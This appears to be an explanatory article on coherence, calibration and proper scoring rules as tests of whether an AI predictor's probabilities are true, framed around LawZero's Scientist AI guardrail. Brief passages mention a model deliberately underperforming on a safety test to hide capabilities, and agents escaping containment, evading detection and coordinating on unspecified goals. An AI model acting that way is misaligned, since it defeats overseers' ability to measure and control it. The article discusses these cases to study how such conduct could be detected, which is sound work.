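# Calibration on resolved outcomes as a test of whether consistent probabilities are true

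## What is the difference between consistent, calibrated and true probabilities?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a statement about the world, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "this company will default within a year". A predictor is any person or system, such as a weather service or a language model, that gives a probability for each statement put to it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language account of an AI design from the Montreal non-profit LawZero, gives the example of a predictor that receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05.

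Someone who wants to rely on that 0.05 can check whether it is consistent with the predictor's other probabilities and whether it fits the weather. A predictor can do well on one check and badly on the other, as a small example shows.

### Four forecasters in one town

Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100, and four forecasters each give a probability of rain every morning. Anna says 70% every day. Bruno says 30% every day. Clara says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. She says 15% on the other 80 days, and it rains on 12 of them. Dmitri says 60% on every day that it rains and 40% on every day that it stays dry.

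A predictor's probabilities are *coherent*, or internally consistent, if together they obey the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1, and rain on both Saturday and Sunday cannot be likelier than rain on Saturday. Someone who gives 60% to rain on Saturday and 70% to rain on both days has made a mistake somewhere, and we can tell before the weekend. But coherent probabilities can still be wrong. All four forecasters are coherent, provided that each gives "no rain" whatever is left over from 100%, yet Anna's probabilities don't match the town's climate.

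A predictor is *calibrated* if, among the statements to which it gives probability p, a share p turn out true. Anna fails, since only 30% of the days she gave 70% were wet. Bruno passes, and so does Clara, because 18 of the 20 days she gave 90% were wet, as were 12 of the 80 she gave 15%. Dmitri fails because he was too timid, giving 60% to days that all turned out wet. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. A wet New Year's Day in Montreal would not refute the probability of 0.05, and a dry one would do little to support it.

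Bruno's record is calibrated and close to useless, because a person wondering whether to carry an umbrella hears the same number every morning. What he lacks is *discrimination*, the extent to which forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. Dmitri has it in full, and a listener who knew his habits could take his 60% to mean "certainly". (The meteorologist Allan Murphy called this property "resolution", a word that forecasters also use, confusingly, for the settling of a question.)

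*Accuracy* is how close the forecasts are to what happened, and both calibration and discrimination contribute to it. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each day's forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Probability of rain | Coherent? | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
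| Anna | 70% every day | yes | no | no | 0.37 |
| Bruno | 30% every day | yes | yes | no | 0.21 |
| Clara | 90% or 15% | yes | yes | in part | 0.12 |
| Dmitri | 60% or 40% | yes | no | fully | 0.16 |

Dmitri, who is miscalibrated, comes out ahead of Bruno, who is not. Coherence does nothing to rank the four.

### In what sense can a probability be true?

The statement about Montreal will turn out true or false, but a probability of 0.05 is neither, so a "true" probability needs a definition. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind LawZero's account, distinguishes three quantities. Q is the predictor's actual answer. P<sub>n</sub> is the *posterior*. To get it, one starts with a prior, which is a set of weights on possible explanations before seeing any evidence, then raises or lowers each explanation's weight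 according to how probable it makes the data. P* is the probability under the process that actually generates events, and nobody knows it.

Q can differ from P<sub>n</sub> because computing power is limited. According to Bengio and colleagues, P<sub>n</sub> can in turn differ from P*, usually because the model does not fit the world, there is too little data, or the prior is bad. For example, a meteorologist might estimate the chance of New Year's rain in Montreal from the records of 1950 to 1980, using a model in which the climate never changes. The posterior might be 5%, even if the arithmetic is correct, while the real chance in 2030 is 12%. A faster computer would bring the meteorologist's estimate closer to 5%, but it would not reduce the 7-point gap between the posterior and the real chance.

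Bengio and colleagues define "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", but add that an honest predictor in this sense can be mistaken. Their "calibrated" is therefore a weaker claim than the same word in weather forecasting. Forecasts that followed the posterior would be calibrated over the long run if events really occurred with the predictor's own probabilities, but only outcomes can show whether they do. Bengio and colleagues also think calibration on average is not enough, since a predictor can achieve it and still occasionally state a falsehood with confidence.

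To avoid the need for outcomes, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) suggests replacing an uncertain statement such as "harm will occur" with a definite one, such as "the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.9 and 0.95". The new statement is either true or false, and enough computation could decide which. But this would only establish a fact about P<sub>n</sub>, and would not change the distance between P<sub>n</sub> and P*.

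### What makes a question resolvable?

A forecast can be checked against the outcome only if people agree beforehand on what counts as the outcome. A question is resolvable when it has a fixed wording, a date by which the answer must be in, and an agreed source for the answer. The Montreal statement doesn't specify whether freezing rain, which sometimes falls there in January, counts as rain, how many millimetres make a rainy day, or whose gauge to use. A better version would be that the weather station at the city's main airport will record at least 0.2 mm of rain, including freezing rain, between midnight and midnight local time.

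Predictions in ordinary life seldom reach this standard. LabDerIA, a Mexican university laboratory, is preparing a ranking of predictions about AI and law. Its *Predictions Ranking Methodology* requires each prediction to have a probability between 5% and 95%, an exact date, and a verification criterion that the forecaster sets in advance. It contrasts these requirements with a 2024 collection whose predictions had no probabilities and no deadlines more exact than "in 2025". The laboratory judged many of those predictions so vague that they could hardly turn out wrong. Such predictions should not improve a forecaster's record, because they cannot damage it.

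Careful wording does not make every statement useful for testing calibration. Some statements resolve too late. For example, a forecast of the sea level in 2100 will be scored long after the decisions that depended on it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) proposes comparing forecasters by their internal consistency instead for such horizons. Other statements concern things that somebody could have observed but nobody did, such as whether it rained on a certain uninhabited island one afternoon in 1950.

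Claims about what an agent intends, thinks or believes are even harder to check. Bengio and colleagues class these as unobservable, so one can generally only infer their probability. This includes an AI system's hidden intentions. Suppose the question is whether a model deliberately did badly on a safety test to conceal what it could do. One can write a related question that is resolvable, such as whether the model's developer will publish a confirmed case by the end of next year. But the answer to that question depends on what the developer publishes. If the model concealed its ability well, nobody reports it, the question resolves "no", and a forecaster who thought concealment unlikely scores well even though it happened.

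AI safety researchers call a closely related problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a system to report what it has learned about things for which its training data contain no example of the right answer. Bengio's strategy is to name such things in ordinary language and rely on the system's understanding of language to carry the meaning over from cases that people have observed. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hard, Bengio replied that the meaning of these unobserved variables might drift. He had arguments against this but could not rule it out completely, and he suggested tests that would compare the meanings with those of an ordinary language model. Such tests seem necessary because scores on resolved questions could remain excellent even if the meaning of the unresolved ones drifted.

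A catastrophe that kills everyone raises a different problem. The question of whether humanity will survive the decade does resolve, but someone can record the answer only if humanity survives. The catastrophe therefore never happens in any question that gets scored, and a forecaster who always puts the risk at zero has a perfect record for as long as anyone is alive to check it.

### Why the matter arises in AI safety

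In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed incidents from the previous several months in which AI agents had escaped their containment, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. One remedy is a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he hopes that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". How well such a guardrail prevents harm depends on how accurate its probabilities are.

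Some designs that might produce trustworthy probabilities split the work between two neural networks, one that proposes hypotheses and another that judges them or works out what they imply. In *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), the two train independently. A "conjecture generator" reads a few labelled examples and writes an explanation, and an "interpreter" applies that explanation to a new item to predict whether it belongs with the others. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early statement of Bengio's design, describes a world model that generates causal theories and an inference machine that turns those theories into probabilities.

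Designs of the latter sort can be checked for agreement between their two networks. By Bayes' rule, a theory's weight after the data must be proportional to its weight before the data multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. If one network's weights and the other network's judgements break this rule, something is wrong, as in the wet weekend example. We can conclude much less if they obey it, because exact calculation is out of reach for any rich theory. In the design that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes, the probability of the data may itself be an estimate from the inference machine, in which case the check compares one learned quantity with another.

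The search for theories can also miss a good one. The same paper compares it to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. If the search misses the right explanation, the two networks can agree exactly and both be wrong. This kind of agreement is just coherence, which Anna also had.

These questions now matter most directly for Scientist AI, a programme at LawZero. Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, founded LawZero in June 2025, and its own summary describes it as building "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". The predictor that received the statement about Montreal is the core of the programme. Before training, a pipeline separates facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records that somebody claimed something, so that the predictor can treat the truth of a claim as an open question. Training then aims at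 the posterior and never rewards an answer for its effects on the world, which is meant to leave the predictor with no incentive to distort its answers. The predictor would first be used as a guardrail for other AI systems. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The formal case for the design mainly concerns hidden goals, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that it does not by itself cover one-off honest mistakes. The formal case also measures safety against P<sub>n</sub>. Bengio and colleagues write that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant dangers.

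Checking outcomes would be the natural way to test whether a guardrail's probabilities are true, but the guardrail's own decisions can prevent those outcomes from being observed. In a toy example from LawZero, a user submits a recipe for a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 30% chance that releasing its answer would lead to harm, and withholds the answer. That decision is surely right, but it means nobody will ever learn whether the 30% estimate was correct.

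Scoring a predictor on resolved questions compares its probabilities with what happened, which checking whether they agree with one another cannot do. The question is how much this comparison adds to consistency, and which of the statements that people most need to trust are ones nobody has been able to score.

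## How much does consistency reveal about accuracy?

Consistency checks are attractive because they can expose a mistake before any outcome is known. Two proofs show the consequences of such a mistake.

### Why incoherence proves an error

The older proof uses bets. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.6 to an event E and 0.6 to not-E, and regards each probability as a fair price. The forecaster will then pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if E happens, and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. Whoever sells both tickets takes in 120 cents and pays out 100 either way. Philosophers call a set of bets that is sure to lose a *Dutch book*. The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any finite set of events, someone can make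 a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if they are incoherent.

A second proof uses accuracy instead of money. Forecasts of 0.6 for E and 0.6 for not-E have a total squared error of 0.52 whether or not E happens. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 always do better, with a total of 0.50. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens, and that no coherent forecast can be beaten in this way. The theorem holds for squared error and for other continuous scoring rules that are proper, meaning that reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, worked out how far the continuity requirement can be relaxed. The philosopher James M. Joyce has used this kind of result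 to argue that anyone who cares only about accuracy should still obey the rules of probability.

A graph shows why the theorem holds and how little it guarantees. One axis is the probability of E, and the other is the probability of not-E. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends are the two possible outcomes. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both ends. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error falls by exactly the squared length of the move, which here is 0.02.

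Where a pair falls along the line matters far more. The coherent pair 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.02 if E happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and the latter is about three times as bad as the incoherent pair's score. An incoherent forecaster can also be a good one. Someone who gives 0.9 to E and 0.2 to not-E has made a mistake, but if E happens they score 0.05, a tenth of the score for the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5.

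An inconsistency alone also doesn't show which probability is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Giving Argentina less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage would be inconsistent with that forecast, but either number could be the wrong one.

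Fluri and his co-authors wanted to test systems whose answers people are not good enough to mark. One was Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. They took 200,000 positions without pawns and rotated or mirrored the board, which does not change who should win. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the engine's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search algorithm that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. Consistency checks are most useful for finding rare blunders like these. Nobody could have identified the positions the engine misjudges from its excellent record of won games.

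### How two networks can agree on a wrong answer

The two networks of a paired design can agree and both be wrong, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a faulty pump has either a worn bearing (hypothesis A) or a loose mounting (hypothesis B), and the two are equally common. A worn bearing makes a pump rattle in 20% of cases, and a loose mounting does so in 60%. A pump with a worn bearing has a 90% chance of breaking down within a month, and one with a loose mounting has a 10% chance, whether or not the pump rattles.

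The sampler is the network that proposes explanations, and the estimator is the network that supplies the probability of the evidence under each explanation. The estimator could have learned the two rattling rates swapped.

| | Correct rates | Learned rates |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rattling under A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Probability of rattling under B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight of A after a rattle | 25% | 75% |
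| Forecast of a breakdown | 30% | 70% |

A sampler that agrees perfectly with this estimator gives A three times the weight of B, as Bayes' rule requires given the estimator's numbers, so the system passes the consistency check. But only about thirty of every hundred rattling pumps break down. The system forecasts 70% for something that happens 30% of the time, as Anna did with rain.

Comparing the system's predictions of rattling with how often pumps rattle would not have helped either. Before anyone listens to the pump, the correct and swapped rates both imply a 40% chance of a rattle (half of 0.2 plus half of 0.6). The error shows up only when pumps break down or a mechanic opens them. Even then, the breakdowns show only that 70% is too high, not whether the fault lies in the rattling rates, the starting weights or the breakdown rates.

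A complete swap is an extreme case, but smaller shared errors could arise in the same way. If the sampler learns by matching the estimator, training brings the two closer together without checking either against what actually happens to the pumps.

### Do more consistent forecasters forecast better?

Coherent forecasters may still be more accurate on average. Paleka, Tramèr and five colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, the experiment most later work builds on. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 written from news articles, all of which resolved in the summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. From these they generated sets of logically related questions, put each question to the forecasters separately, and checked the answers against ten consistency rules.

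To compare violations of different rules, they measured the size of the Dutch book, which is the largest profit a trader could guarantee in an automated market that uses the forecaster's probabilities as prices. For a statement with probability p and its negation with probability q, this profit is −2 log(√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q)). The pair 0.5 and 0.6 gives about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing a check. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 also misses a total of 1 by ten points, but gives nearly 0.06, because the same gap counts for more near certainty.

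The last two columns below give the correlation, across forecasters, between violations of each rule and the Brier score. A positive number means that more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Does "always 50%" pass? | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same probability for a paraphrase | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
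| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three statements | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |
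| P(A) = average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | no | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule for conditional probabilities did best, with a correlation of 0.92 on the market questions. The simplest rule did much worse. On the news questions, forecasters who broke the negation rule more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. One reason may be that some of the rules are too easy. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% passes seven of the ten, and on the news questions the three that this forecaster fails were the three most closely related to accuracy. (The pattern is less clean on the market questions.)

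The number of forecasters was small, and models that are better at one task tend to be better at other tasks too. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions, not far below the correlations for all ten rules together. A second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, had higher correlations with the Brier scores than the exam did, at 0.85 and 0.66.

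Paleka and Tramèr's team also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program prompted a model with several related questions, calculated the coherent probabilities that a trader would bet on against the model's answers, and returned the corrected probability for the original question. The program's forecasts became more consistent on the rule used for the correction, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

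The theorem that a coherent replacement always scores better applies to the total score for the whole set of forecasts, so individual forecasts can still get worse. Suppose the forecasts for E and not-E are both 0.6, and both are corrected to 0.5. If E happens, the forecast for not-E improves but the forecast for E gets worse, so someone who only asked about E receives a less accurate forecast.

Training for consistency has given more encouraging results when it also included known answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports training a model with both a penalty for exploitable probabilities and a Brier-score term on statements whose truth was known. This removed the incoherence and made the model more accurate on facts than a control model. However, a further test traced a meaningful share of the improvement on negations to the known answers, so the results do not show that the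 penalty would be enough on its own.

The 2024 project also produced 3,000 consistency checks for testing later models, built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used them to test an eight-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting. After the training, the guaranteed profit fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the rule for "A and B", but violations of the negation rule got worse. Once the questions resolve, researchers will be able to see whether consistency in 2024 and 2025 predicted accuracy three or four years ahead.

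### What do newer models show?

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) divided a stock's possible next-day returns into four ranges and asked 15 models for the probability of each range and each combination, fourteen events in all. In one case the answers were 0.40 for a small fall, 0.38 for a small rise and 0.82 for one or the other, although the first two add up to 0.78. The profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

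The two rankings were nevertheless similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Consistency was therefore a good guide to which model was more accurate, but a very poor guide to the size of the difference. Daily stock returns are close to unpredictable, which probably explains why far more consistent models were only slightly more accurate here.

Coherence also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, and some increased its incoherence about tenfold. Asking about all fourteen events in one prompt made it almost perfectly coherent, although the prompt contained no new information about the stock. The method of extracting a probability also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far the open model Qwen3.8-27B broke the negation rule, and got 0.293 when taking the probability from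 the model's first output token but 0.122 when the model wrote the number out.

A model may also have learned to pass well-known consistency tests. Psychology textbooks discuss at length the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating "A and B" as more likely than A. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five recent models made this error in at most 10% of cases, and three never made it. But the same models got the order wrong about 30% of the time on questions where a larger dose should have made an effect more likely.

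*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports the test closest to Scientist AI. Each of seven models read a short file of invented records, such as several newspapers' reports on whether a textile plant would close and how often each paper had been right before. In separate sessions, the model gave the probability that the plant would close, the probability that one of the papers was careful, and the probability of closure if that paper was careful or careless. The correct answers in this example are 0.307 for closure, 0.258 for a careful paper, 0.114 for closure if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These are consistent because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash compared each model's direct answer with the figure its other answers implied.

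Because the records were invented, Potash could calculate the right answer every time. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), and answers with a large gap were on average two to five times as far from the truth as answers with almost none. Part of this is unavoidable, because if two numbers that should be equal are far apart, at least one is far from the truth.

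Numbers that agree can still be wrong. Where the gap was negligible, the models' average errors were still equivalent to about 5 to 10 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Some of that error comes from records that used words like "usually", which have no exact value. The implied figure was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39 to 49% of cases, depending on the model. A large gap is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer but gives little help in finding a better one.

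### Can consistency find the truth without any labels?

Some researchers have hoped to use consistency to find correct answers as well as flag errors. A language model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions even if its internal activations contain the right answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find that answer using only logical properties of truth, such as the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

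Contrast-consistent search takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives it to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Each time, a small probe converts the model's activations into a probability that the answer is correct, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two terms. The first, (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the square of the smaller probability, which rules out a probe that always answers 0.5.

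Burns and colleagues trained the probe without correct labels. Across five models and ten datasets, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When they put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall. They argued that the method works because few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy its constraints.

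Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the consistency conditions by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe has a training loss of exactly zero if it gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question contains the letter k, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so they also tested what probes learn in practice. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many had learned to detect the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes tended to predict her opinion.

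The disagreement is mainly about whether more constraints would solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect that they would rule out arbitrary features, such as the presence of the word "banana", but not the beliefs of another person, such as Alice, because those can be as consistent as the truth. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features this consistent, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that predicting internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Their argument seems stronger, since a person can be wrong about the world and still pass every consistency check, and internet text includes the views of many such people.

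*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that requires more than logical consistency. It searches for a set of labels that obeys simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, and in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Models fine-tuned on these labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones, scoring 77.0% against 78.1% on checking school mathematics and 90.9% against 92.0% on common misconceptions.

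Logic accounts for only part of this result, and most of it came from what the model had learned in pretraining. On the misconceptions test, dropping the logical rules made the results only moderately worse. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a similar theoretical account, in which the search for coherence uses no labels but the pretrained model serves as the prior, so the process as a whole is semi-supervised. When Wen and colleagues made up a standard that the model could not have learned in pretraining, under which the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, their algorithm did no better than guessing.

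In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) then tested a range of such methods on less convenient data. They did not run Wen and colleagues' full algorithm, but they included a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as they were about mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed, because people would mainly use the methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

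### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

The Dutch book argument assumes that forecasters will bet at the probabilities they give. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for its probabilities on open Metaculus questions, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 50% should bet that the event will happen.

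No model bet on the side that matched its probabilities more than 79% of the time, and for the GPT models the figure was often below half. Seeing the market price might have led a model to revise its probability, but moving part of the way towards the market should only make the bet smaller, not reverse it. The bets weren't random either, since the models mostly bet on the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed the goal that the bets were meant to serve.

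In another experiment, the models estimated the chance that a patient had diabetes from some of the patient's measurements, and then again after seeing the rest. For most models, the second estimate was less accurate than both the first and the estimate calculated from the model's own numbers using Bayes' rule. Unlike in Potash's test, enforcing consistency would usually have helped.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Pal and colleagues found such mismatches even in models that were accurate or well calibrated on the same tasks. Scoring a model's stated probabilities against outcomes tests only those statements, so if the model also takes actions, they need a separate test.

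## How do proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities?

A scoring formula turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. A badly chosen formula rewards forecasters for stating probabilities they do not believe. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes this problem at the US Weather Bureau. A forecaster could ignore the scoring system or "hedge" by issuing whichever forecast would score best. Brier remarked that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather.

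A *scoring rule* is a formula that scores a forecast probability against the outcome. Under a *proper* rule, no report has a better expected score, by the forecaster's own lights, than the probability the forecaster actually believes. Under a *strictly proper* rule, every other report has a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

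### A natural score that fails

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of an improper rule, in which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecast of 80% earns 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. Forecasts closer to the outcome earn more, but the rule can still reward a forecaster for misreporting a probability. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will land on six. The true probability is 1/6, so a forecaster who reports q earns an average of q/6 + 5(1−q)/6, which equals 5/6 − 2q/3. Reporting 17% earns about 0.72, reporting 5% earns 0.80, and reporting 0% earns 0.83.

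Under this score, the best report is 0% for any event with a real probability below 50% and 100% for any event above 50%. A guardrail trained with this score would learn to give 0% to an action that had a 40% chance of causing harm.

Penalising the distance between forecast and outcome amounts to the same rule, because that distance is one minus the probability given to what happened. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that penalising a power of the distance gives a proper rule only if the power is two. Cubing the distance errs in the other direction, so someone who believed the die had a 17% chance of landing on six would do best to report 31%.

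Some proper scoring rules give forecasters little reason to report their exact probabilities. One such rule counts how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50%. An honest report maximizes the expected count, but someone who believes 60% expects the same count after reporting 99%, so the rule is not strictly proper.

### Why squaring the error works

Let p be the real probability of an event and q the forecaster's report. The event happens with probability p, which costs (1−q)², and fails to happen with probability 1−p, which costs q². The expected Brier score is therefore

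p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (p−q)²

Only the second term depends on the report. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is strictly best. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, Anna and Bruno both lose 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 because neither distinguishes wet days from dry ones. Anna, who always says 70%, loses another (0.3 − 0.7)² = 0.16, which brings her to the 0.37 in the table.

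Brier's original score adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. In the paper's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 and forecasting 20% every time 0.44, while the actual forecasts, which varied by occasion, scored 0.19. Distinguishing one occasion from another therefore improved the score much more than knowing how often it rains.

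If p is the forecaster's own belief, the formula shows that forecasters should expect to score best by reporting that belief, even if it is inaccurate. A newcomer who sincerely thought it rained in the town on half of all days would report 50% and score 0.25, worse than Bruno.

If p is instead the frequency with which such events really occur, the formula shows which report will do best over many questions, whatever anybody believes. This is why proper scoring rules are useful for training. Adjusting a model to score better on resolved questions pushes its reports towards what actually happens, even if the model had no honest belief to report at the start. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, a forecaster who calculates with the posterior P<sub>n</sub> has every reason to report P<sub>n</sub>, but the outcomes reward reports that are close to P*. (All this assumes that the forecaster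 cannot influence the event, since anyone who could would also gain by making it more predictable.)

### The logarithmic score

Good's rule of 1952 takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected loss is −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q). Subtracting the loss from an honest report leaves the cost of misreporting:

p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. The slope of the expected loss with respect to q is (q−p)/(q(1−q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p.

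Language models learn to predict the next word under the log score, so ordinary pretraining already uses a proper score, though on text rather than events. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens loses infinitely many points. Metaculus prevents this by allowing only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even within those limits, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 points if it doesn't.

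There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and a graph shows how to construct them. Its horizontal axis is the real probability, and its vertical axis is the expected score, with higher scores better. A curve shows the best achievable expected score at each probability. Any fixed report is a straight line on this graph, because its expected score is an average of its scores for the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For honest reports to score best, the line for the report q must touch the curve at q and lie below it everywhere else. The curve must therefore be convex, meaning that it bends upwards throughout, and any such curve produces a strictly proper rule whose lines are its tangents. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, the curve is −p(1−p), and the gap between the curve and the tangent at q is (p−q)².

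*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general result of this kind in 1956, for questions with finitely many possible answers, and Gneiting and Raftery with the complete version. Between the two, in 1971, Leonard Savage made such rules part of the foundations of subjective probability.

### When a prize depends on more than the score

A proper scoring rule is guaranteed to reward honest probabilities only if forecasters want the best average of that particular score. Meteorologists often convert scores into *skill scores*, which measure improvement over a reference such as the local climate. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper rule. But Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for skill scores based on the Brier score, the advantage from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts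 grows.

Prizes can cause a similar problem. Metaculus divides prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, and pays nothing for a negative total. It acknowledges that a forecaster whose total is near zero might win slightly more by exaggerating, but considers the effect small enough to ignore.

The timing of a resolution can also reward dishonest forecasts. The question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. If scores were averaged only over the days before resolution, forecasters could gain by saying nearly 100% at first, when the question could only resolve "yes", and lowering the number later. To prevent this, Metaculus keeps the remaining days in the average and gives each of them a score of zero.

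### What counts as a large error?

The best report is the same under every strictly proper rule, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize other reports. For smooth rules, Buja and colleagues show that when an event has probability p and the report is q, the slope of the expected loss is (q−p)w(q), where the weight w(q) depends on the rule. The Brier score has a weight of 2 at every report. The log score has a weight of 1/(q(1−q)), which is 4 at a report of 50%, about 100 at 1% and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

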